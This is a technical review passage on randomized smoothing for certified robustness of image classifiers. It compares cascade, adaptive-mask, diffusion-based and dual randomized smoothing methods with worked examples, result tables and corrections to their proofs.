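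where the minimum covers every higher level σ_j and every class B other than A, and p_{j,B} is B's share of the votes at σ_j. Levels below σ_k don't matter, because the cascade never reaches them while A keeps its majority at σ_k. (The appendix prints the distance for the higher levels as the minimum of zero and another number, which could never be positive. It should be the maximum.)

For example, suppose a cascade classifies a photograph of a cat at σ = 1.0 and then, if no class has a majority, at σ = 0.25. At σ = 1.0, 45% of the noisy copies give "cat" and 40% give "dog", so the cascade moves to σ = 0.25, where 99% give "cat". No perturbation of norm less than 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58, can change this majority. But "dog" could reach one half at σ = 1.0 after a perturbation of norm 1.0 × Φ⁻¹(0.6), or 0.25. The certified radius is the smaller of these two distances, 0.25. If no wrong class had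 more than 20% at σ = 1.0, the second distance would be at least 0.84 and the certified radius would be 0.58.

The 45% vote for "cat" at σ = 1.0 doesn't limit the radius, because if a perturbation raises it above one half, the cascade stops earlier and still returns "cat". The noise level can therefore jump from 0.25 to 1.0 inside the certified ball. This doesn't contradict the limit that Súkeník and colleagues derived, because that limit applies to certificates based only on the vote at x under σ(x). The cascade also measures the votes at the higher noise levels, which rule out the worst-case classifier. However, a high vote for another class at one of those levels can shrink the radius.

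Raising the threshold p₀ makes it harder for rival classes to reach, but also for the winning class. The two distances become σ_k(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p₀)) and σ_j(Φ⁻¹(p₀) − Φ⁻¹(p_{j,B})). In the example, p₀ = 0.6 makes them 0.52 and 0.51, which doubles the certified radius. However, the radius shrinks by 0.25 for every image that the cascade classifies at σ = 1.0. On CIFAR-10, raising p₀ from 0.5 to 0.6 increased plain accuracy from 81.1% to 83.9% but reduced certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 21.7% to 16.9%.

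### Sampling errors and abstentions

The certificate needs a lower bound on A's share at σ_k and upper bounds on the other classes at every higher level. To keep the total failure probability at α, Jeong and Shin divide α by the number of levels the cascade has used. This is slightly too lenient, because that number depends on the votes. Dividing by the total number of levels would be safe and barely change the radii. They also compute the upper bounds from Goodman intervals, which are a large-sample approximation, whereas Clopper–Pearson bounds are exact.

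The cascade abstains on the basis of the whole vote. Discarding individual noisy copies is riskier, and *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* shows why with a one-dimensional example. A filter keeps only the noisy copies on which the base classifier is more than 90% confident. With σ = 1, these are the copies below −1, labelled 0, and those above 1, labelled 1. At x = −0.1, label 0 has 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the standard formula gives a radius of 0.19. This is too large, because by symmetry the prediction changes at x = 0, only 0.1 away. The formula fails because the share of discarded copies changes with x. Counting the discarded copies in the total and using the full formula with p_A and p_B gives the correct radius of 0.1.

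### Fine-tuning the denoiser

The cascade needs a base classifier that works at several noise levels. Jeong and Shin use a diffusion model, which can remove noise of any strength, followed by an image classifier. When they trained a separate network with Gaussian noise at each level, the cascade's plain accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.7%, compared with 80.5% for the shared denoiser. Separately trained networks are more likely to assign different labels to the same image.

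In a cascade, lower noise levels cannot correct a confident wrong answer from a higher level. Such an error can occur when the denoiser turns a noisy picture of one object into a clear picture of another. Jeong and Shin therefore fine-tune the denoiser with two additional losses and leave the classifier unchanged. The Brier loss is the squared distance between the predicted class probabilities and the correct label. They skip this loss for confident errors. The anti-consistency loss compares two noisy copies of the same training image. If both copies receive the same wrong label, this loss keeps one prediction fixed and spreads the other's probability across the classes.

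The two losses work against each other. With fixed noise at σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, 43.8% of images were errors with a low vote share and 7.6% were confident errors. The cascade without fine-tuning reduced low-vote errors to 5.0% but raised confident errors to 14.5%, because each extra level adds another chance of a confident error. Fine-tuning with the anti-consistency loss alone lowered confident errors to 11.4%. The final version, which uses both losses, increased ACR from 0.579 to 0.645 but raised confident errors to 16.8%, even though fine-tuning was meant to reduce overconfidence.

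### What the cascade gained

The table compares the fine-tuned cascade with fixed noise and the original denoiser, using 10,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001. The radius columns give certified accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Noise levels | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 89.5 | 59.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.527 |
| | 0.5 | 75.3 | 50.6 | 31.0 | 14.3 | 0 | 0.646 |
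| | 1.0 | 48.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | 11.8 | 6.4 | 0.530 |
| | cascade, 0.25 and 0.5 | 85.1 | 53.3 | 32.9 | 14.9 | 0 | 0.680 |
| | cascade, all three | 79.6 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 16.2 | 8.8 | 0.645 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 78.8 | 61.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.517 |
| | 0.5 | 65.8 | 52.2 | 38.6 | 23.6 | 0 | 0.703 |
| | 1.0 | 30.6 | 25.8 | 20.6 | 17.0 | 12.6 | 0.538 |
| | cascade, 0.25 and 0.5 | 76.6 | 54.6 | 39.8 | 23.0 | 0 | 0.743 |
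| | cascade, all three | 72.5 | 44.0 | 27.5 | 19.9 | 14.1 | 0.775 |

Jeong and Shin emphasize that the three-level cascade raises plain accuracy on ImageNet from 30.6% to 72.5% compared with fixed noise at σ = 1.0. Certified accuracy at radius 2.0 also rises slightly. But the cascade certifies far fewer images at radius 1.0 than fixed noise at σ = 0.5 (27.5% against 38.6%). The two-level cascade is a clearer success, adding about ten points of plain accuracy over fixed noise at σ = 0.5 while losing almost no certified accuracy at larger radii.

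They also compared the cascade with the semi-elastic method, using the noise levels that Súkeník and colleagues had assigned to the CIFAR-10 test images. The cascade certified a much wider range of radii with better accuracy. This is unsurprising, because semi-elastic noise levels differ little between images, while the cascade's differ by a factor of four.

The additional votes make the cascade slower. Sun and colleagues measured an average of 20.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 seconds for fixed noise. Images that reached the third level took 42.2 seconds.

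### The preference for large noise

Sun and colleagues object that the cascade picks the largest σ that can certify an image, even if a smaller one would give a larger radius. Suppose that 55% of an image's noisy copies are classified as "cat" at σ = 1.0, and 99.9% at σ = 0.25. The cascade stops at σ = 1.0 with a radius of 0.13, although fixed noise at σ = 0.25 would certify a radius of 0.77. This probably explains much of the three-level cascade's weakness at medium radii. Sun and colleagues propose a method that learns which σ suits each image, and it certifies more images than the cascade at most radii.

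In their appendix, Jeong and Shin describe an alternative without this preference. It takes votes at every level and returns the class with the largest value of σΦ⁻¹(p). This value changes by at most 1 per unit of distance for any class and level, so the certified radius is half the gap between the winner's value and the highest value of any other class. In the example, "cat" wins with 0.77 at σ = 0.25, and the highest value for "dog" is −0.25 at σ = 1.0, which gives a radius of 0.51. They preferred the cascade because this rule always needs votes at every level and abstains more often when the system can classify only a few noisy copies.

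### Adaptive smoothing and the noise budget

In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024), one noisy copy of an image determines how the system makes a second. The first copy, m₁, is the original image x plus noise at level σ₁. A neural network turns m₁ into a mask w, which gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1. The system multiplies x by w and adds fresh noise to produce m₂. It then combines m₁ and m₂ into one image and classifies it. The system repeats this procedure many times, and the resulting classifications are the votes.

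The certificate uses differential privacy, which limits how well an observer can tell from a randomized output which of two similar databases produced it. Here the databases are the images x and x + δ. In the Gaussian version, a procedure has privacy level μ if distinguishing its outputs on x and x + δ is at least as hard as distinguishing a standard normal variable from a normal variable with mean μ and variance 1. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image gives μ = ‖δ‖/σ. The prediction cannot change if μ is below ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which is equivalent to the standard certificate.

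When a procedure combines two noisy copies, their values of μ² add up. The total is ‖δ‖²(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²), the same as for a single copy at a level σ that satisfies

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

The certified radius is then the standard one with this σ. If σ = 0.5, for example, both copies can have a noise level of 0.71. Lyu and colleagues use this equal split, with σ₁ = σ₂ = √2·σ, in all their experiments.

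The sum is valid even though the mask depends on the input, because the mask network's only input is m₁. For any value of m₁, the mask and the noise in the second copy are the same whether the input was x or x + δ. Only the mean of m₂ differs, as in the standard proof. An attacker can make some values of m₁ more likely than others, but the term ‖δ‖²/σ₁² already accounts for this. This argument does not cover UCAN's certification-wise noise, because UCAN's networks compute the noise parameters directly from the image.

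Adapting the second copy does not reduce the certified radius. Two independent copies at noise levels σ₁ and σ₂ contain as much information as one at level σ, and a weighted average recovers all of it. However, the mask network's input is noisier than in standard smoothing, by a factor of √2 under the equal split.

### Why the mask helps only against ℓ∞ attacks

Masking pays off when it lets the second copy use less noise. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most r, the masked image changes by at most r‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the mask. An unmasked image with d values could change by r√d. The second copy can therefore use noise of σ₂‖w‖/√d instead of σ₂ without exceeding its share of the budget. The certificate covers any attack whose ℓ∞ norm is below

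(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / (2√(d(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²))).

If the mask keeps one ninth of the pixels and σ = 0.5, the noise in the second copy falls from 0.71 to 0.24. Averaging with the first copy lowers the noise in the retained pixels to about 0.22, less than half the 0.5 that standard smoothing would use for the same certificate.

An attacker with an ℓ2 limit could put the entire change into the retained pixels, so the mask would not justify weaker noise. Sun and colleagues therefore say the method does not generalize to the ℓ2 norm. This is true of the gain from masking, but the composition theorem holds for ℓ2 attacks.

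### Results with adaptive masks

Lyu and colleagues built a test in which much of the image is irrelevant. They placed CIFAR-10 images at random positions along the edges of larger background photographs. The table shows plain accuracy in per cent at σ = 0.5, averaged over three training runs. The fixed mask is the same for every image.

| Image width in pixels | Fixed noise | Fixed mask | Semi-elastic noise | Adaptive mask |
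|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (no background) | 63.6 | 64.8 | 59.1 | 64.0 |
| 48 | 64.3 | 64.1 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
| 64 | 63.0 | 62.5 | 45.1 | 69.9 |
| 96 | 56.6 | 59.5 | 10.8 | 69.8 |

The adaptive mask's advantage grows with the size of the background. At σ = 1.0 and a width of 96, it reached 56.3%, compared with 41.3% for the best alternative. The tests used a failure probability of 0.05 instead of the usual 0.001. They covered only 200 images, so differences of one or two points mean little, but a gap of 15 points is convincing. Semi-elastic noise did no better than guessing on the largest images. Lyu and colleagues ran its published code unchanged, so constants chosen for ordinary CIFAR-10 images may have contributed.

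A more realistic task is to decide whether a person's mouth is slightly open in a photograph of their face, with random cropping moving the mouth around the image. A fixed mask learned to keep almost the whole image, while the adaptive one concentrated on areas likely to contain the mouth. At σ = 0.5, adaptive noise raised plain accuracy from 91.0% with fixed noise to 94.3%. It raised certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.004, about one brightness level out of 255, from 45.0% to 79.3%.

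On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the gains were much smaller. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at radius 0.001 rose from 48.9% to 50.5%, and standard accuracy hardly changed. Most of these photographs probably have less content that a mask can safely remove. The method also roughly doubles the computation time, from 12 to 26 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image without an added background.

### Many noisy steps with a diffusion model

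The theorem of Lyu and colleagues allows any number of steps, but their noise levels must be fixed in advance. A follow-up, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), relaxes this requirement for ℓ2 attacks. The method starts from pure noise, which a diffusion model turns into an image over 20 steps. At each step, the model predicts a clean image, and the system moves this prediction part of the way towards x and then adds fresh noise. The diffusion model sets the noise strength separately for each pixel based on the current noisy image, so the noise is anisotropic and depends on earlier steps.

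A privacy filter gives each pixel a total budget of 1/σ². Each step that uses x subtracts from this budget, and subtracts more when the noise is weaker. Once the budget is used up, the remaining steps no longer use x. The standard radius for the chosen σ is then sound, even though the individual noise levels aren't known in advance. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* applies the same kind of composition to other multi-step procedures in which earlier results affect how far a perturbation can shift each later step.

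On 250 ImageNet photographs, the best version for each σ gave mixed results. At σ = 1.0, it certified 61.2% at radius zero, compared with 62.0% for single-step denoising. At σ = 1.5, it certified 46.8%, compared with 38.4% for single-step denoising and 45.6% for DensePure, which adds noise to the image once and then denoises it over many steps. At σ = 2.0, the figures were 32.0%, 26.8% and 31.2%. The lead over DensePure is three photographs at σ = 1.5 and two at σ = 2.0, a small gain for the computation needed to run a large diffusion model up to 20 times for every noisy copy.

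The printed algorithm also starts each pixel's budget at 1/σ, while the proof requires 1/σ². These are equal at σ = 1.0, but at σ = 1.5 and 2.0 the printed version would reveal too much of the image for the stated certificate. If the experiments used this version, the accuracies at these two values of σ, where the method did best, are too high.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) also uses composition, combining noise in the training algorithm with Gaussian noise at prediction time so that one certificate can cover an attacker who tampers with both the training data and the input.

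## Dual randomized smoothing: certifying the choice of noise level

Sun and colleagues propose dual randomized smoothing as an alternative to the cascade, which tends to select large noise. Their method trains a neural network to predict the best σ for each image. An attacker could try to change that prediction, so the system smooths it as well. Picking σ from a short list is a classification task, so ordinary randomized smoothing can certify that the choice stays the same under small perturbations.

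The paper appeared in December 2025, and Sun and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same name for a different method, which addresses how certified radii shrink in high dimensions.

### Two votes and two radii

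The system has a list of allowed noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and two smoothed models. It certifies an image x as follows:

1. Add noise at a fixed level σ_e to many copies of x. A diffusion model removes the noise from each copy, and a small network, the variance estimator, votes for one of the allowed levels.
2. Use the winning level as σ(x). If its share of the votes is q, the standard formula gives R_σ = σ_eΦ⁻¹(q), and no perturbation smaller than R_σ can change the winner.
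3. Add noise at level σ(x) to new copies of x, remove it with the diffusion model and classify the results. If the winning class has a share p_A, its radius is R_c = σ(x)Φ⁻¹(p_A).
4. Return this class with the certified radius min(R_σ, R_c).

Suppose σ_e = 1.0, x is a photograph of a cat, and the lower bound on the estimator's share of votes for 0.5 is 0.90. Then R_σ = 1.0 × 1.28 = 1.28. If the lower bound on the classifier's share of votes for "cat" at σ = 0.5 is 0.99, then R_c = 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. The certified radius is the smaller of the two, 1.16, which is the same as with fixed noise at σ = 0.5. If the estimator's lower bound were 0.60, R_σ would be 0.25, and the certified radius would fall to 0.25 even though the classifier's votes had not changed.

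The noise level σ_e is the same for every image, so the estimator is an ordinary smoothed classifier. Sun and colleagues set σ_e to at least the largest level on the list. Sampling 10,000 noisy copies caps R_σ at about 3.2σ_e, so a smaller σ_e would limit the images that need the most noise.

This choice makes the estimator's task harder. Some images need a small σ because heavy noise makes them unrecognizable, yet the estimator has to identify these images under the heaviest noise. Its votes must also agree more often to certify a larger radius. With σ_e = 1.0, a certified radius of 0.5 requires at least 69% of the votes to agree, a radius of 1.0 requires 84%, and a radius of 2.0 requires 97.7%.

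When deployed, the system takes both votes again for each image, usually with fewer noisy copies. It stores no past inputs, so the order of inputs doesn't matter, and separate devices give the same answers apart from sampling error.

### Why a locally constant noise level is enough

Let g(x, σ) be the smoothed answer at x under noise level σ, and let R(x, σ) = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) be the standard radius there. Theorem 4.1 assumes that σ(x) takes a single value throughout the ball of radius R_σ around x₀. It then guarantees

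g(x, σ(x)) = g(x₀, σ(x₀)) whenever ‖x − x₀‖ < min(R_σ, R(x₀, σ(x₀))).

The proof has two steps. First, the noise level σ(x) equals σ(x₀) within R_σ of x₀, so the system gives the same answer there as one that uses σ(x₀) everywhere. Second, the theorem for fixed noise guarantees that this answer is g(x₀, σ(x₀)) within the standard radius.

The conference version gives the standard radius as R(x, σ(x₀)), measured at the perturbed input x instead of the original input x₀. The statement is still true, apart from possible ties at the boundary, because a certified ball around x that contains x₀ guarantees the same answer at both points. But it can't certify anything in practice, because nobody can take votes at every possible perturbed input. In a later version, Sun and colleagues give the correct formula and mention a formalization in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

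If R_c is wrong with probability at most α and R_σ with probability at most β, the combined certificate fails with probability at most α + β (Theorem 4.2). This follows from the union bound, which doesn't require the two errors to be independent, so both votes could use the same random noise.

Sun and colleagues keep the total failure probability at 0.001 by allowing 0.0005 for each vote, which barely reduces the certified radius. With 100,000 noisy copies at σ = 1.0, of which 99% agree, the classifier's radius falls from 2.290 to 2.288.

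### The limit on differing noise levels still applies

Súkeník and colleagues' limit on how much σ can vary within a certified region holds for any type of proof, although Sun and colleagues credit their Lipschitz argument with avoiding it. Theorem 4.2 takes the certificate for fixed noise as given, so its derivation doesn't matter.

The method avoids the limit because it never uses the votes at one noise level to certify an input that receives another. Suppose x₀ receives σ = 0.5 and a point 0.01 away receives σ = 1.0. With a worst-case base classifier, the predictions at the two points could differ. Dual smoothing allows this, but the estimated noise level changes within 0.01 of x₀, so a correct R_σ and the certified radius are both at most 0.01.

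Sun and colleagues are right that their σ(x) is much more flexible than a semi-elastic one. It can jump by a factor of four just outside the certified ball, whereas the semi-elastic experiments allowed changes of 1% or 2% per unit of distance.

### The cost of borders between noise levels

Every border between two noise levels acts as an additional decision boundary. On a path from an image that receives σ = 0.25 to one that receives σ = 1.0, the certified radius must fall to zero somewhere, even if the classifier confidently labels every image on the path a cat at both levels.

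Having the classifier vote at more than one noise level could recover much of this lost radius. Suppose 55% of the estimator's votes are for 0.5 and nearly all the others are for 0.25, so that R_σ is only 0.13. If "cat" wins with 98% at σ = 0.5 and 99.9% at σ = 0.25, its certified radii are 1.03 and 0.77 respectively. No perturbation smaller than 0.77 could make the estimator choose 1.0, which has almost no votes. The system would therefore answer "cat" at either of the other two levels and could certify a radius of 0.77 instead of 0.13. This requires the classifier to vote again and the failure probability to be split further. Sun and colleagues do not test such a rule.

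*CertMoE* (2026) applies a similar approach to mixture-of-experts language models, in which a router sends each part of a text to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. It smooths the router's choice by randomly masking parts of the input. It certifies that the selected experts stay within a larger pool, because requiring the router to always select the same experts can restrict the model unnecessarily. A second certificate covers the output of the sub-network built from that pool.

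### Training the estimator and the classifier

The estimator learns from examples of good noise levels. Sun and colleagues create these examples by estimating the classifier's certified radius for every training image at every allowed level, using 100 noisy copies each time. They discard images whose radius is zero at all levels.

The obvious label for an image would be the level with the largest radius, but some mistakes matter more than others. If an image has radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at the three levels, a wrong choice loses the whole certificate. If the radii are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it loses little. The training therefore uses soft labels, which give level σᵢ the weight

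yᵢ = exp(R_c(x, σᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(R_c(x, σⱼ)).

For the first image, the best level has a weight of 0.71 and each of the others 0.14. For the second, the largest weight is 0.36 and the other two are 0.32. Estimators trained this way choose the best level less often than those trained with ordinary labels, but they make fewer serious mistakes. Certified accuracy improves at almost every radius.

A second term in the objective, the consistency loss, is meant to increase R_σ. It penalizes differences between the estimator's output on individual noisy copies and its average output, as well as an average that doesn't clearly favor one noise level. With this loss, the estimator chooses the best level less often, but R_σ limits the certified radius for far fewer images. On CIFAR-10, the loss slightly lowers certified accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones.

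The consistency loss has more weight for images with a large classification radius, because these also need a large R_σ. The weight depends on the classifier's radius at one of the noise levels that the estimator predicts for the noisy copies. Sun and colleagues use the largest of these levels on CIFAR-10 and the smallest on ImageNet, where demanding too much stability did more harm than good.

They then fine-tune the classifier on noisy copies of the training images that have passed through the diffusion model. The estimator sets the noise level for each image. On CIFAR-10, they train a new estimator for the fine-tuned classifier, but they skip this step on ImageNet because of the computation it requires.

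Training takes 19.5 hours on a single graphics card for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, Sun and colleagues used about 5,400 GPU-hours (128 cards for 42 hours) just to find the best noise levels. Much of this work may be unnecessary, because on CIFAR-10 an estimator trained on a fifth of the images performed almost as well. A much smaller estimator network also gave similar results.

### Routing between expert classifiers

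The certificate allows a different classifier at each noise level. The system chooses the same σ everywhere within R_σ of x, so it can also use a network that specializes in that σ. The estimator then routes inputs between these expert networks, and its training labels come from each expert's radius at its own noise level.

Sun and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with one expert for σ = 0.25 and another for σ = 1.0. One version of the system used the same off-the-shelf classifier for both experts. Another used a classifier fine-tuned for σ = 0.25 and a network with state-of-the-art results at large radii, and it achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness. An improved expert helps only with the images the router sends to it, so the router's errors still limit the gain.

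In 2021, Mueller and colleagues combined a standard network and a robust one in a similar way, using a deterministic method to certify the router. A smoothed router can choose among more than two networks. The experts don't have to use smoothing, because any certified network supplies a radius that can replace R_c. Sun and colleagues leave this extension to future work.

### Results against the cascade

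The table shows certified accuracy in per cent, computed with 10,000 noisy copies and a total failure probability of 0.001. The allowed noise levels were 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10, and 0.5 and 1.0 on ImageNet. The "best fixed level" row shows the best result among σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, chosen separately at each radius. The fixed-noise classifiers were not fine-tuned.

| Dataset | Method | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
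|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | best fixed level | 86.6 | 57.0 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 4.9 |
| | fixed at 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| | cascade, fine-tuned | 76.5 | 39.2 | 21.3 | 11.4 | 5.3 |
| | dual | 68.3 | 41.3 | 19.9 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| | dual, fine-tuned | 70.5 | 45.3 | 24.7 | 12.5 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | best fixed level | 80.4 | 70.6 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 24.0 |
| | fixed at 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
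| | cascade, fine-tuned | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| | dual | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| | dual, fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned dual system certifies 6.1 points more images than the cascade at radius 0.5 and 3.4 points more at radius 1.0. The paper's abstract reports these gains as relative improvements of 15.6% and 15.7%. The cascade's plain accuracy is 6 points higher. It retries with a smaller σ when no class wins a majority, whereas the dual system uses only one noise level per image.

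Some of the advantage comes from fine-tuning. Without it, the dual system is still ahead of the fine-tuned cascade at radius 0.5, but behind at 1.0 and above. The cascade fine-tunes the denoiser while the dual system fine-tunes the classifier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how each method chooses σ.

On ImageNet, the dual system leads at radii from 0.5 to 1.5 but falls 8.2 points behind at 2.0. A radius of 2.0 is possible only with σ = 1.0. The cascade tries this level first on every image, so it can certify everything that fixed noise at σ = 1.0 would. The dual system can certify an image at 2.0 only if at least 97.7% of the estimator's votes are for σ = 1.0. The weaker consistency loss used for ImageNet probably makes such large majorities rarer.

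Another version of the paper reports a larger advantage on ImageNet, with certified accuracy roughly 1.5 times the cascade's at these three radii. Sun and colleagues could not run the cascade's public code on ImageNet, so they copied its results from Jeong and Shin, who used a different classifier and three noise levels. The conference version compares against a two-level cascade instead, and its relative gains are smaller, between 8.6% and 17.1%.

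The dual system takes 22.6 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image, about 60% longer than fixed noise and 12% longer than the cascade takes on average. This time is the same for every image, unlike the cascade's.

### Results against a fixed noise level

Fixed noise is a stronger baseline. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the fine-tuned dual system certifies 45.3% of images, while fixed noise at σ = 0.25 certifies 57.0% without fine-tuning. The dual system exceeds the best fixed level only at radius 1.5 and above, by one or two points. On ImageNet, it is below the best fixed level at every radius in the table.

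The "best fixed level" row combines several systems, and a defender can deploy only one. A single fixed level of 0.5 still does better than the fine-tuned dual system at every reported radius up to 1.25 on CIFAR-10 and up to 1.5 on ImageNet. It fails at larger radii only because of the sampling cap.

Dual smoothing lets a single system cover a wider range of radii. Compared with fixed noise at σ = 0.5, the fine-tuned system loses about 4 points of certified accuracy at radii 0.5 and 1.0 on both datasets, but it certifies 6.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 17.0% of ImageNet images at radius 2.0. Compared with σ = 1.0, it adds 22.5 points of plain accuracy on CIFAR-10. A defender who knows which radius matters would do better to choose one σ for that radius.

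The results without fine-tuning use the same classifier as the fixed levels, so they show how much certified accuracy is lost because of the estimator. A perfect choice of σ for each image would certify at least as many images as the best fixed level at every radius, apart from a tiny reduction from splitting the failure probability. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the dual system is 15.7 points below the best fixed level. Poor choices of σ and small values of R_σ must account for the gap.

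The dual system can also be compared with a random choice of noise level. Suppose each device set its noise level once, before receiving any image, with a 72% chance of σ = 1.0 and a 28% chance of σ = 0.5. Every device would have a sound certificate, and the average certified accuracy at radius 2.0 would be 3.5%, the same as for the dual system without fine-tuning. The dual system is clearly better in plain accuracy (68.3% against 55.0%) and at radius 0.5 (41.3% against 36.9%), but worse at radius 1.0 (19.9% against 21.9%) and 1.5 (7.6% against 10.6%). The ImageNet results follow the same pattern. The estimator's choices thus help at small radii, but at larger ones, certifying those choices lowers certified accuracy by more than the choices raise it.

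A shorter list of noise levels reduces this problem. Sun and colleagues tested several lists on CIFAR-10 using the classifier without fine-tuning. Adding 0.75 to the original three levels lowered certified accuracy at every radius. At radius 0.5, for example, it fell from 41.3% to 35.0%. They suggest that choosing between four levels and certifying the choice is harder for the estimator.

With only 0.25 and 0.5 on the list, σ_e could also fall from 1.0 to 0.5, so the estimator's inputs were less noisy. Plain accuracy was 78.4%, nearly 5 points higher than with fixed noise at σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy was 48.4% at radius 0.5 and 25.9% at radius 1.0, compared with 49.5% and 28.6% for the fixed level. The two-level system did better than the three-level one at every radius up to 1.5, but it cannot certify anything above about 1.6.
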